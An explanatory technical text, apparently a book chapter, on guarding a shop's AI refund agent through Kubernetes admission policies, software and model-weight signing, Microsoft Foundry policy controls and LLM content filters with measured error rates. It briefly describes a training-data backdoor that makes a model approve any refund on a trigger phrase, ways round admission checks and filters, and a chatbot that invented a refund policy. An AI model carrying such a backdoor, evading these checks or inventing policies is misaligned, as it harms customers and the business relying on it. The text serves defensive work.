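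A webhook also needs a service that somebody has to run and secure. *KEP-3488*, a Kubernetes enhancement proposal, proposed that the API server evaluate the rules itself. Administrators write the rules in the Common Expression Language (CEL) and store them in the cluster as ValidatingAdmissionPolicy objects. This feature has been generally available since version 1.30 (Learnk8s, *Validating Admission Policies with Kubernetes (GA in 1.30)*). Its counterpart for changing requests, MutatingAdmissionPolicy, became stable in version 1.36 in April 2026. In announcing that release, Kubernetes (2026) promised less delay and simpler operation than with webhooks, but gave no timings.

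| | Webhook | CEL policy |
|---|---|---|
| Latency | A network call for each matching request; mutating webhooks run one after another, so their delays add up | Evaluation inside the API server, without a network call |
| Outage | If the service is down, a preset failure policy settles every matching request | No separate service to fail, but a faulty rule or setting can still cause errors |
| Expressive power | Any program, which can query a staff directory, an image registry or other objects in the cluster | Expressions over the request, the old and new object, its namespace and parameter objects |

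A rule that the owner label must name a current employee needs a webhook, because a CEL expression cannot query the staff directory. The shop could approximate this rule with a CEL policy that reads a list of teams from a parameter object, if somebody keeps the list up to date.

OPA Gatekeeper and Kyverno are policy engines that run as services in the cluster and receive requests through webhooks. Gatekeeper evaluates rules written in Rego, the language the shop uses to check its tool list, so a team that already knows Rego from its pipeline can reuse it. Kyverno's rules are ordinary Kubernetes manifests. Both projects have since added support for CEL, so the choice between an engine and the built-in policies no longer depends mainly on language. An engine still offers features that the API server lacks, such as reports on objects already in the cluster.

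### A policy for the refund agent

The shop wants every pod to use images from its own registry (the server that stores its packaged software), to contain no privileged container, and to carry a label that names its owner. A privileged container has nearly the same power over a machine as a program that runs on it without any isolation. This CEL policy expresses the three rules:

```
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
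kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
metadata:
  name: agent-rules.shop.example
spec:
  failurePolicy: Fail
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: [""]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
      operations: ["CREATE", "UPDATE"]
      resources: ["pods", "pods/ephemeralcontainers"]
  variables:
  - name: containers
    expression: >-
      object.spec.containers
      + object.spec.?initContainers.orValue([])
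      + object.spec.?ephemeralContainers.orValue([])
  validations:
  - expression: >-
      variables.containers.all(c, c.image.startsWith("registry.shop.example/"))
    message: "Images must come from registry.shop.example"
  - expression: >-
      !variables.containers.exists(c, has(c.securityContext) &&
      has(c.securityContext.privileged) && c.securityContext.privileged)
    message: "Privileged containers are not allowed"
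  - expression: >-
      has(object.metadata.labels) && "owner" in object.metadata.labels
    message: "An owner label is required"
```

The first four lines state the type and name of the object. `failurePolicy: Fail` makes the API server treat an error in the policy as a violation. Under `matchConstraints`, the policy selects requests to create or update pods. The empty `apiGroups` entry stands for the core group of object types, which includes pods. The policy must cover updates because a user can change the image of an existing pod.

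The entry `pods/ephemeralcontainers` covers containers added to a running pod for debugging. Requests to add them go to a subresource, a separate part of the Kubernetes API that a rule for `pods` alone does not match. With version 1.36, Kubernetes published an example policy against privileged containers that includes debugging containers in its expression but matches only `pods`, so it would miss the request that adds one.

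The variable `containers` joins the lists of ordinary, start-up, and debugging containers. If a list is missing, the question mark prevents an error and `orValue([])` supplies an empty list.

All three validations must be true. The first requires every image name to begin with the address of the shop's registry, including the final slash. Without the slash, an image from `registry.shop.example.attacker.net` would pass. The second requires that no container has `privileged` set to true, and the third requires the pod to have an `owner` label.

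The `has` tests in the second rule prevent false positives by checking that a field exists. *KEP-5793*, another Kubernetes enhancement proposal, contains a shorter policy that reads `c.securityContext.privileged` directly. Many harmless manifests omit `securityContext`, which causes a CEL error, and `failurePolicy: Fail` then causes them to be rejected. A missing field had the opposite effect in the shop's Rego rule for the tool list, where it let the file pass.

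A policy does nothing until a second object, the binding, activates it, as in the example in Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy*. The shop's binding applies the policy everywhere except in `kube-system`, the namespace for the cluster's own components:

```
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicyBinding
metadata:
  name: agent-rules-binding.shop.example
spec:
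  policyName: agent-rules.shop.example
  validationActions: [Deny]
  matchResources:
    namespaceSelector:
      matchExpressions:
      - key: kubernetes.io/metadata.name
        operator: NotIn
        values: ["kube-system"]
```

The release pipeline submits this manifest:

```
apiVersion: v1
kind: Pod
metadata:
  name: refund-agent
  namespace: agents
  labels:
    owner: payments-team
spec:
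  containers:
  - name: agent
    image: registry.shop.example/refund-agent:4.2
```

A developer who wants to try something quickly submits another one by hand:

```
apiVersion: v1
kind: Pod
metadata:
  name: refund-agent-test
  namespace: agents
  labels:
    owner: payments-team
spec:
  containers:
  - name: agent
    image: docker.io/someone/refund-agent:latest
    securityContext:
      privileged: true
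```

| Rule | `refund-agent` | `refund-agent-test` |
|---|---|---|
| Image from the shop's registry | true | false |
| No privileged container | true | false |
| Owner label | true | true |
| Verdict | allow | deny |

Teams usually create pods indirectly by submitting a Deployment, an object that states how many copies of a pod should run. A Kubernetes component then creates the pods. The shop's policy lets a faulty Deployment through and rejects its pods afterwards, so the developer's command succeeds but no agent starts. A similar policy for Deployments would report the fault immediately. The shop should keep the policy for pods as well, because pods can also come from scheduled jobs and other types of object.

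The policy checks only the images that containers run, so a pod could still mount a model from an untrusted registry as a volume. Support for such volumes became stable in Kubernetes 1.36, and Kubernetes suggests using them to distribute models. The older ImagePolicyWebhook doesn't check them either. The shop needs a fourth rule to cover these volumes.

Even with this addition, the image rule checks only the image's address. Anyone who can write to the shop's registry can place an unreviewed image there, and it will pass this rule. To establish who built an image, the shop needs a signature check at admission.

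### Failure policy, timeouts and exemptions

According to the Kubernetes API reference, the failure policy applies when a rule raises an error, not when it evaluates to false. The default is `Fail`. Under `Ignore`, the API server would still reject a privileged container that a rule forbids, but it would disregard a rule that it could not evaluate.

For webhooks, the failure policy also applies when the service does not respond in time. The administrator can set the timeout from 1 to 30 seconds, and the default is 10. Because mutating webhooks run one after another, three that each time out after 10 seconds delay a request by 30 seconds, even if they all fail open.

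A webhook that fails closed can prevent its own recovery. If a cluster requires Kyverno to approve every new pod and all copies of Kyverno stop at once, the API server cannot get approval for the pods that would replace them. Administrators avoid this by exempting Kyverno's own namespace. A webhook can also lock everyone out if it intercepts the requests that the cluster uses to check identities and permissions. *KEP-5793* therefore specifies that, from version 1.37, the API server no longer sends these requests to webhooks by default.

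A webhook that fails open avoids these problems, but anyone who can crash or overload its service can then get any pod admitted. In Kyverno 1.5, from 2021, the fallback when automatic configuration was disabled was a set of webhooks that covered all resources and failed open, according to Kyverno's *Dynamic Webhook Configurations*. CEL is the better choice for the shop's three rules because they need no outside information, and the policy can fail closed without depending on another service.

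Exemptions can be a larger gap than outages. Anyone allowed to create pods in `kube-system` can run a privileged container there despite the shop's policy, so by Anderson's reasoning these people are part of the gate. The Kubernetes documentation also warns that if a webhook selects objects by label, users may avoid it by setting the labels themselves. The shop's binding instead uses a label that Kubernetes sets to the namespace's name and that users cannot change.

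Emergency overrides are weak if the admission controller accepts the sender's claim without checking it. With ImagePolicyWebhook, a user can add a "break-glass" annotation to a pod, perhaps with a ticket number, and Kubernetes does not validate it. A condition on a newer webhook can instead use the authorisation system to check whether the sender has permission to skip the webhook, so the administrator decides in advance who may override it.

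### Warnings, audits and objects older than the rule

The binding of a CEL policy specifies which actions follow a violation: Deny, Warn or Audit. Warn lets the request through and returns a message to the sender, and Audit adds the violation to the cluster's audit log. The Kubernetes documentation describes Warn and Audit as a useful combination. Kubernetes does not allow Deny and Warn together because the sender would receive the same message twice.

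The shop can run its policy with both Warn and Audit for two weeks before it switches to Deny. If the audit log shows that 40 pods from the analytics team have no owner label, the shop can fix them before the rule causes an outage. Warnings alone might not reveal the problem, because when a Deployment creates a pod, a Kubernetes component sends the request and receives the warning, so the developer never sees it.

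Admission controllers act only on requests, so a two-week trial does not cover pods that nobody creates or updates during that time. Pods that started before the rule keep running, and a privileged agent could remain in the cluster for months. If its machine then fails, Kubernetes tries to create a replacement and the policy rejects it, causing an outage.

Gatekeeper and Kyverno also run background scans, which check objects already in the cluster against the rules and report violations. The scans leave violating pods running, so someone must decide whether to replace them. The API server does not run such scans for its own CEL policies, so a team that uses only those policies needs another tool to find violations in existing objects.

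### The bootstrap gap and policies on disk

All the policies described so far are objects in the cluster, which causes two problems. The first is the bootstrap gap, the time between when a new cluster's API server starts accepting requests and when someone creates the policies. The gap can be long after a restore from backup. A privileged pod that starts during the gap keeps running afterwards, because the policies don't apply to running pods.

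The second is the self-protection problem. Kubernetes does not apply webhooks or ordinary policies to changes in the objects that configure them, because a faulty rule could otherwise block its own repair. A user with sufficient permissions can therefore delete the shop's policy, start a privileged container and then restore the policy. *KEP-5793* considers using the permission system to forbid such changes, but rejects the idea because Kubernetes would need to redesign that system to support deny rules, and the bootstrap gap would remain. Tools that recreate missing policies from a repository also leave that gap open, and they restore a deleted policy only after a delay.

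Manifest-based admission control, an alpha feature in version 1.36, addresses both problems. Kubernetes' *Manifest-Based Admission Control* explains that the administrator puts policies or webhook configurations in files on the API server's disk and names the directory in the server's start-up configuration. The API server loads the files before it is ready to serve requests, and nobody can view or change these policies through the Kubernetes API.

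Every such object must have a name that ends in `.static.k8s.io`. With the feature enabled, the API server refuses to create ordinary admission objects with this ending, so an administrator reading a log can tell where a rejection came from. To move the refund agent's policy to disk, the shop would rename it `agent-rules.static.k8s.io` and add the same ending to the binding's name.

Policies on disk can also protect policies in the cluster. An example policy from Kubernetes rejects any update or deletion of an admission object with the label `platform.example.com/protected: "true"`. It checks the label on the old version of the object, so nobody can remove the label and then delete the object. But it protects only the object types it lists. If a protected policy reads its permitted registries from a parameter object of an unlisted type, an attacker can add a registry to the parameters without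 changing the policy.

Policies on disk avoid that weakness because they cannot refer to any object in the cluster. This rules out parameter objects, so the shop would have to write its registry's address into the file, as the policy above does. Webhooks configured on disk must have a fixed web address, since the cluster's internal network may not be available at start-up. In exchange, the policy works even when etcd is down.

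If a file is invalid at start-up, the API server fails closed by refusing to start. The refund agent's existing pods continue to serve customers, but nobody can update or replace them until an administrator corrects the file. If somebody introduces an error while the server is running, the server keeps the previous valid policies and logs the error. An administrator who does not check the log or the related metric may then wrongly believe that a new rule is in force.

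In a cluster with several API servers, each server reads its own configuration files. If an administrator updates only two of three servers, the same manifest may pass or fail depending on which server receives it. Each server publishes a short value computed from its files, called a hash, so that monitoring software can detect the difference.

The feature reduces the number of people who can remove a policy, but anyone who can write to the API server's disk still can. On a managed service, where a cloud provider runs the API server, the feature is available only if the provider offers access to it. *KEP-5793* also names reduced visibility as a drawback, because users cannot list the policies that apply to them.

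The first proposal for defining admission webhooks in files dates from April 2020. The feature reached beta in Kubernetes 1.37, released on 26 August 2026. *KEP-5793* specifies that the beta is on by default, but it has no effect until an administrator supplies a directory. Kubernetes has scheduled the next release, version 1.38, for 16 December 2026. Before the feature can become stable, the proposal requires feedback from at least two production users and stable use in production for two releases. So far, the evidence for the feature comes more from its design and tests than from operating experience.

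### Reads and running containers

Admission controllers do not check requests to read objects. If the refund agent's account has permission to read secrets, the agent can fetch the payment service's password without an admission check. The shop has to withhold that permission at the authorisation step. An admission rule can act earlier, rejecting pods that attach a particular secret, because a pod's manifest lists what it attaches.

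A container can also start without an admission check. Someone with access to a machine's disk can place a manifest there, and the local Kubernetes component will run it as a static pod without first going through the API server. Opening a command line in a running container goes through the API server, and an admission controller can block the connection, but if it allows the connection, it does not check the commands that follow.

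What admission can check about the agent's behaviour depends on where the shop keeps its settings. If the refund limit is in a ConfigMap, a Kubernetes object for configuration, changing it requires a write to the cluster. With the limit stored under `max_per_call`, a CEL policy for that ConfigMap can enforce the maximum:

```
int(object.data["max_per_call"]) <= 200
```

If someone deletes the entry, the expression raises an error and `failurePolicy: Fail` rejects the change. The shop would then have the same rule at the merge gate and at admission. If the limit is inside the image or in a separate database, the admission controller cannot read it.

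Once the container is running, the agent's work does not pass through the API server. A customer's message, the model's reply and a tool call to refund $260 travel between the container and other services, and none of them is a request to change an object in the cluster. The pod `refund-agent` passed every rule in the shop's policy, and it would have passed even if its prompt had told the agent to refund everyone who asked.

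## Checking the origin and approval of models and agents, since 2021

A gate can reject an unreviewed image in the shop's own registry only if it has evidence of who built the image and from what source. The need for such evidence became pressing in December 2020, when security researchers discovered that attackers had inserted malicious code into updates from SolarWinds, a maker of network management software, while the company was building them. SolarWinds signed the updates as usual, and thousands of customers installed them. In 2021, Google proposed SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework for recording how software was produced, and the Linux Foundation announced Sigstore, a free service for signing software.

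### From a file to a verdict

The check begins with a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short value called a digest. The usual choice is SHA-256, which produces a 256-bit digest. The digest of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello", which differs by a single bit, begins with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to produce two different files with the same SHA-256 digest, so a gate can identify the right file by comparing its digest with the expected one.

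When the shop's pipeline builds version 4.2 of the refund agent, the registry stores the image under the digest of a short file that lists the digests of the image's parts. A change to any part therefore changes the digest of the whole. The build platform then writes an attestation, a signed statement about the image. The usual format comes from in-toto, an open-source project for securing software supply chains. An in-toto statement has a subject (the file and its digest) and a predicate (the claim about it). If the claim is about how somebody built the file, it is called provenance. Simplified, the statement for the refund agent reads:

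```
subject      registry.shop.example/refund-agent
             sha256:9f2c41...
predicate    SLSA provenance, version 1
  source     shop/refund-agent, branch main, commit 7d31c0a
  workflow   release.yml
  builder    the hosting platform's build machines
```

Signing normally requires the shop to guard a secret key for years, but Sigstore makes this unnecessary. The build job creates a key for this one signature and gets a token from the build platform that identifies the workflow and its repository. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the key to that workflow for ten minutes. The job signs the statement, deletes the key and sends a record of the signature to Rekor, a public log that accepts only additions. Since the certificate soon expires, the gate later needs proof that the signature was made within those ten minutes. In Rekor's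 second version, from 2025, a separate timestamp service supplies this proof. The shop can also search the log for signatures that somebody else made in its name, but this doesn't prevent them.

At admission, a webhook looks up the statement for the image's digest and verifies the signature and the log entry. It then compares the signer, source and builder with those the organization expects.

| Image | Statement for this digest? | Valid signature? | Expected signer and source? | Verdict |
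|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 4.2, built from main by the release workflow | yes | yes | yes | allow |
| The same image with one byte changed | no | – | – | deny |
| The changed image, with a new statement that a developer signed on a laptop | yes | yes | no | deny |
| An image that the release workflow built from a test branch | yes | yes | no | deny |
| An image built from main after somebody merged a limit of 2,000 dollars | yes | yes | yes | allow |

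The third row shows why the gate must require a specific signer. Anyone with a Google or GitHub account can get a certificate from Sigstore, so a gate that accepts any valid signature also accepts an attacker's. Even if the developer's statement lists main as the image's source, the certificate identifies who signed it.

The gate must also ensure that the cluster runs the image it checked. The "4.2" in `refund-agent:4.2` is a tag, which anyone with write access to the registry can usually move to another image after the check. To prevent a mismatch, a mutating controller can replace the tag with the image's digest before the webhook verifies the image.

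### How far to trust the build

The statement is only as trustworthy as the system that wrote it. SLSA's *Build* track grades build systems by the kinds of tampering they address. The last column shows how the levels apply to the shop.

| Level | Requirement | Tampering addressed | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | None | Anything |
| L1 | Provenance that shows how the package was built | Mistakes, but no deliberate tampering | Whoever replaces the image can also rewrite the provenance |
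| L2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the provenance | Changes after the build | A malicious step inside the build may misuse the signing credentials |
| L3 | A hardened build platform | Changes during the build | The platform faithfully builds a bad change from main |

The SolarWinds attack took place during the build, so L2 would not have stopped it. To reach L3, the platform must keep builds from influencing one another and keep the signing credentials away from the build steps that developers write. Those steps then cannot forge the provenance, even if an attacker controls one of them.

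None of these levels covers the fifth row of the first table, where the bad change was already in the source. Version 1.2, which SLSA lists as current, therefore reintroduces a Source Track that an earlier version had dropped. According to SLSA, the track's second level now focuses on history and provenance, meaning a record of how the source changed. The highest level requires two people to review every change. The admission gate could then require a source attestation as evidence that a commit had passed the merge gate, but it would inherit the merge gate's weaknesses. At Bashi AI, an approval that an agent submitted through Manji's account would have counted as a second person's review.

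A cluster that starts hundreds of pods does not have to repeat all these checks each time. SLSA also recommends a format for verification summaries. A verifier examines the evidence once and signs a summary of the result, and the admission gate then checks only that summary. This saves time, but the gate would admit any artifact for which the verifier signed a false summary.

### Signing model weights

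Suppose the shop runs its agent on an open-weight model, whose developer lets others download the weights (the numbers learned in training). Its 8 billion parameters, at two bytes each, take up 16 gigabytes, usually in several files stored alongside others for settings and vocabulary. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released version 1.0 of a tool for signing such collections of files. The tool hashes every file, lists the file names and hashes in an in-toto statement, and signs the statement through Sigstore or with the organisation's own key. To verify a model, the shop hashes the files again and compares the new hashes with those on the list. It should also reject any file that isn't on the list, because some model packages include code that runs when a program loads them.

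Changing one byte of the 16 gigabytes alters one parameter in 8 billion, and the model will probably answer customers as before. The gate still denies it because the file's digest no longer matches. The digest alone can't be used to tell a disk error from sabotage.

A signature check also fails on legitimate conversions. If the shop compresses the weights to one byte per parameter so that they fit on a cheaper processor, every weight file changes and the developer's signature no longer applies. The shop then has to sign the converted model itself. The model's provenance should include the digest of the original weights and the name of the program that converted them, so that an auditor can trace the model back to the developer. The same applies to a model that the shop trains further on its customer emails.

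Large models can take too long to hash within a webhook's 30-second limit. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, which a machine hashing one gigabyte per second needs 140 seconds to process. Packaging the weights as an image and mounting them as a volume avoids this problem. The pod's manifest can then name the digest, and the webhook only has to find a valid signature for it. The machine that downloads the weights hashes them and rejects bytes that don't match. If the agent fetches its weights from a file server after it starts, the admission gate has nothing to compare, so the agent's start-up code must verify them.

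It is unclear how many organisations do any of this. No one seems to have published measurements for 2025 or 2026 of how often companies verify a model's signature before deploying it. Public log entries would not show this, because they record signing but not verification. A site that distributes models could count the signed ones, but not the customers who reject unsigned ones.

### What a valid signature proves

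A valid signature on the refund agent's image is strong evidence that the shop's release workflow signed exactly these bytes. The provenance adds what the build platform recorded about the source and build process, but neither the signature nor the provenance is evidence that the agent behaves well.

Verifying a model's signature does not detect malicious training data. Suppose somebody plants examples in the training data that teach a model to approve any refund when a message contains a certain phrase. The developer doesn't notice and signs the finished weights. The shop's gate verifies the signature and correctly admits the model, because the weights did come from the developer. Listing the digest of every dataset in the provenance would help the shop find the affected models once somebody had discovered the planted examples, but it would not reveal the examples.

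The shop's pipeline can also sign a test result, such as version 4.2 passing 190 of 200 cases in the evaluation suite. If the admission gate requires a signed result, it can reject a version that skipped the evaluation. The signature ties the result to the version's digest, so nobody can reuse it for another version. Signing does not make up for types of attack that the suite fails to test.

Signatures also remain valid after a signed image turns out to be faulty. If the shop finds that version 3.9 refunds the same order twice, its image still has a correct signature from the correct workflow, and anyone allowed to create pods could start it again. The gate therefore needs a minimum version or a list of withdrawn digests, which somebody has to keep up to date.

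### Models behind an API

Many agents use a model that runs on its vendor's machines. The shop sends text to the vendor's API (the interface through which other programs use the model) and gets text back, so it has no weights to hash. The encrypted connection shows that the answer came from the vendor's server, but the shop knows the model behind it only by name. The vendor could compress the model, alter its hidden instructions or send some requests to a smaller model without changing any digest the shop holds.

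The shop can reduce this uncertainty by requesting a dated version, where the vendor offers one, instead of a name that always refers to the latest model. It can also rerun its evaluation suite daily, though this would often miss a small decline. Some processors can sign a measurement of the software they have loaded, which would let a vendor prove which weights are running. The vendor would have to offer this and publish the digest, and the customer would have to trust the processor's maker.

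### Approved lists in Microsoft Foundry

An organisation that has no weights to hash can still decide which models its staff may use and have its cloud provider enforce the list. Microsoft Foundry, a cloud service for building and running agents, does this through Azure Policy, which applies rules to resources in Microsoft's cloud. Azure Policy works much like an admission controller. A rule set to Deny rejects a request that violates it, while one set to Audit allows the request but marks the resource as noncompliant.

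Microsoft's *Your Agents Are Running. But Are They Safe and Compliant?*, from November 2026, divides the policies into five categories. The effects in the last column come from Microsoft's documentation of the individual policies and a second announcement from the same day.

| Category | What the organisation can restrict | What happens to a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Models and publishers, including a ban on preview models | The approved-model rule blocks it at creation under Deny, or reports it under Audit |
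| Agents | Agent types, and container images for agents that Microsoft hosts | Described as a restriction on what can be created or run, without a list of effects |
| Tools | Types of tool, tool servers and connectors | A configuration check; a custom rule can block unapproved connections at creation |
| Network destinations | Where hosted agents may connect | A configuration check; a separate control acts on traffic at run time |
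| Safety controls | Required protections, such as filters for harmful content | Reported after a scan |

Microsoft's documentation is clearest about models. The administrator lists approved publishers and model identifiers. Microsoft says that when the rule's effect is set to Deny, an attempt to deploy an unlisted model fails with an error. A new rule takes at least 15 minutes to start working, and noncompliant resources typically appear on the dashboard within 24 hours. If a rule fails to block a deployment, Microsoft recommends checking, among other things, that its effect is not still set to Audit.

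The model list identifies models by name, so the shop relies on Microsoft to keep serving the same model under each name. Approving a publisher is looser, because it also covers models the publisher hasn't released yet. The rule applies only to models deployed through Microsoft's service, so if the agent's code calls another vendor's API, the shop needs a network rule to stop the call.

Microsoft writes that the policies restrict which kinds of agents can be created and which images hosted agents can run. This suggests that the policies block unapproved agents and images, but the shop should try to deploy an unapproved image before relying on that, as Microsoft advises customers to do with an unlisted model.

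The same announcement describes two separate controls on tools. Azure Policy checks the configuration, such as whether a tool server is on the approved list, while settings in each project govern which tools an agent can use at run time. Customers can also write their own rules. An example from Microsoft denies any new connection to an outside service whose category isn't on a list of allowed categories. The rule checks only the category, so it cannot distinguish a trustworthy server from a hostile one of the same kind.

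Network rules are split in the same way. According to *Control where your hosted agent connects with network egress* (Imam, 2026), the part that acts on traffic was still in preview in September 2026 and not intended for production. Imam's example sets the default action to Deny but the mode to Audit, so a reviewer who reads only the default action could mistake a trial run for a working block.

Safety controls are the weakest gate of the five. Microsoft describes these policies as a way to "mandate minimum guardrail controls", but Azure Policy reports a violation only after scanning the deployments, and someone must then correct the deployment manually. The four built-in rules for content filters that Microsoft listed in March 2026 could only be set to Audit or Disabled. The November announcement extends the category to jailbreak protection (against attempts to bypass a model's safety rules)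 and custom controls, but doesn't mention a blocking effect.

Suppose a developer deploys the shop's model with too weak a filter just after a scan, and the next scan comes 24 hours later. At 10,000 customer messages a month, about 330 will reach the model before anyone sees the violation, and more will follow until somebody fixes it. An administrator can also exempt a deployment altogether. Microsoft suggests this for test environments and for old deployments that cannot meet new requirements. If the shop's refund agent is an exempt old deployment, it can keep a weak filter while issuing real refunds.

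Compliance with the policy shows only that the required filter is switched on at the required strictness, not how many attacks the filter catches.

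## Filters on what a model reads and writes, since 2022

The first widely used type of guardrail for language models judges text. The content filters that Microsoft lets customers require are of this type. In August 2022, OpenAI gave developers using its models free access to a filter that scored text for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm. Two open systems followed in 2023.

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails is a toolkit for arranging checks around a model. The developer writes example phrases and short conversation scripts. When a message arrives, the toolkit finds the closest examples, uses a language model to identify the user's intent, and follows the script for that intent if there is one. For example, a shop could script a fixed answer to legal questions. Meta's Llama Guard is a single model that labels a conversation safe or unsafe based on a list of harms it is given. NeMo Guardrails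 can call Llama Guard as one of its checks.

### From message to reply

Suppose a customer emails the refund agent that her kettle arrived broken, and includes her card number. The email and the reply pass through four steps:

1. **Input check.** The shop's software holds the email and runs its filters. One of them replaces the card number with the words "card number removed".
2. **Model call.** The model receives the edited email, its standing instructions and the order history, and drafts a reply.
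3. **Output check.** The software holds the draft and runs a second set of filters, which look for abuse or another customer's address.
4. **Result.** The software sends the draft, blocks it and sends a standard message, redacts part of it, or has a model rewrite it.

Redacting or rewriting a message lets the conversation continue, but it can change what the message means. If the filter mistakes the order number for a card number and redacts it, the agent can't find the order. Ligatti and colleagues would call this a failure of transparency, even though the filter blocked nothing.

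An agent also reads text that the customer didn't send, such as a courier's note or a web page. This text arrives after the check on the email, so it needs its own check.

### Patterns, classifiers and written policies

The simplest filters are pattern rules. A rule for card numbers can look for 16 digits and then test whether the last one matches a checksum of the others. It is fast and always gives the same answer for the same text, but it would also redact about a tenth of random 16-digit order numbers, because they pass the checksum by chance. Pattern rules are poor at detecting meaning, because people can write the same threat in countless ways.

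A trained classifier handles varied wording better. People or other models label thousands of examples, and training adjusts the classifier until its scores match the labels. The developer then sets the score above which the filter blocks text. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama Guard and similar filters use a predefined list of 6 to 14 harms. Llama Guard accepts a different list in its prompt, but it must be short.

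Lists of harm categories omit many of the problems that concern a business. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after its chatbot invented a refund policy. The invented policy contained no hate, violence or other content that a harm classifier is built to flag.

The third type of filter is a language model that applies a written policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two such models, which interpret the developer's own policy each time they classify a text. The shop can add "do not promise a refund that our terms do not provide for" without retraining the model. According to OpenAI's technical report, as reported by TechInformed, classifiers trained on many labelled examples can still do better on some complex risks, and the computing power the models need and the delay they add may rule out running them on all traffic.

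Written policies also contain exceptions, which these models handle badly. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,000 conversations, each with three policies of increasing difficulty, and asked which rules each conversation violated. The table shows how often two of the models named exactly the right rules.

| Policy | GPT-5.5, the best model overall | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b |
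|---|---|---|
| Independent rules | 54.0% | 38.6% |
| With exceptions and conditions | 35.3% | 2.0% |
| The same structure, with invented concepts | 12.9% | 0.2% |

A common mistake was to apply an exception because one phrase resembled its condition. If the shop refunds old kettles only after a safety recall, a customer who mentions a recall of a different kettle might mislead the filter. The measure is strict because one wrong rule among about 29 counts as a failure, even though a gate that only has to allow or block could still make the right decision. When Zhang and colleagues asked gpt-oss-safeguard-120b about one rule at a time and supplied the relevant context, its score on policies with exceptions rose from 2.0% to 42.3%.

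Asking about each rule separately takes more computation. Pitis and colleagues reduce the computation by having their model process the conversation once and then score every rule against the stored result, with no rule influencing another. For each rule, the model answers yes, no or not applicable. On one high-end graphics processor, it checked 1,000 rules against a conversation of about 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in 1.81 seconds.

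### Checking a reply as it appears

Chatbots usually stream their replies, showing each token as soon as the model produces it. The shop can hold the reply until it is complete, or check it in pieces. Suppose a reply has 300 tokens in 12 sentences, and the model writes 50 tokens per second:

| What the software does | Wait for the first words | What the customer may read before a block | Checks |
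|---|---|---|---|
| Holds the whole reply | 6 seconds and one check | Nothing | 1 |
| Holds each sentence | Half a second and one check | Sentences that passed | 12 |
| Holds each token | One token and one check | Tokens that passed | 300 |
| Shows text while the check runs | One token | Everything up to the verdict | Varies |

Checking a reply in smaller pieces shortens the wait but gives the filter less text to judge. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that checks one sentence while the model writes the next, so the customer sees only sentences that have passed. In the paper's tests, it caught 90.5% of unsafe replies within two sentences. A monitor described in *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) came within 5% of the performance of filters that had the complete text, using on average the first 18% of a reply's tokens.

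Repeated checks also give a filter more chances to be wrong. If each of the 12 checks had an independent 1% chance of a false positive, the filter would interrupt 11% of harmless replies. Yu and colleagues count a harmless reply as a false positive if the filter flags it at any point, and by that measure their own filter's rate was 7.4% across five test sets. Llama Guard 3's rate was 59% on the test set that Yu and colleagues built, but only 10% to 15% on the other four, so the 59% probably reflects the test set as much as the filter.

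Speed matters most when the software checks every token. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) divides the time for one check by the time the model takes to write one token. If the ratio is below 1, the check finishes before the next token is due. At 50 tokens per second, the model takes 20 milliseconds per token, so a filter that takes 40 milliseconds per check has a ratio of 2. If the software withholds unchecked tokens, a full 300-token reply then reaches the customer after about 12 seconds instead of 6.

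Blocking the rest of a reply doesn't undo what the customer has already read. The shop avoids this problem with refunds because its software waits for the complete tool call before passing anything to the payment service.

### How often filters are wrong

Published error rates differ widely. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests 18 filters from other groups, using labels that three language models assigned by majority vote. *Exstill* (2026) compares its developers' own filters with four public ones. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) covers agents that control a body, such as a household robot. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) and Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) report on their developers' own filters.

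| Filter | Source | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-8B, on prompts | Wu and colleagues | 9.1% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B, on replies | Wu and colleagues | 14.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard and two Qwen3Guard models | *Exstill* | 17.8% to 29.2% |
| Llama Guard, on what the agent takes in | *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* | 2.7% |
| Llama Guard, on what the agent plans | *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* | 18.4% |
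| COGNIT-Guard | *COGNIT-Guard* | 0.4% |
| Anthropic's filter for weapons of mass destruction | Cunningham and colleagues | 0.05% of real traffic refused |

The filter with the lowest figure has a narrow task. Few ordinary conversations resemble a request for help with a nerve agent, so a low refusal rate is easier to reach for that filter than for one that covers hate or fraud. COGNIT-Guard's figure is based on one false alarm in 238 harmless texts, so the true rate could be 2%. The two Llama Guard rows show that moving the same filter to a different point can multiply its false alarms almost sevenfold.

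The two filters from Wu and colleagues in the table were the best balanced of the 18, but they still missed 9.6% of unsafe prompts and 10.6% of unsafe replies. Llama Guard 4 missed unsafe text far more often than it flagged safe text, while Google's ShieldGemma models did the opposite. All of these filters become less reliable when people try to evade them, and Wu and colleagues found large drops even among the best.

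Suppose 20 of the shop's 10,000 monthly messages are harmful and the shop uses PolyGuard-8B. At the error rates Wu and colleagues measured, the filter would catch 18 of the 20 but also block 909 harmless messages, so 98% of the messages it blocked would be harmless. The shop's messages may well be easier to judge than the test prompts, but the shop can only find out by running the filter on its own traffic without blocking. Adjusting a filter afterwards may also be difficult. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a separate test of 19 filters, reports that many commercial services, including those of Microsoft and Amazon, return no explicit confidence score.

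The delay that filters add varies as much as their accuracy. COGNIT-Guard takes about 22 milliseconds on a specialised processor, which no customer would notice in an email exchange. Nearly all the filters in the robot study slowed the agent down, and the slowest made tasks take 20 times as long.

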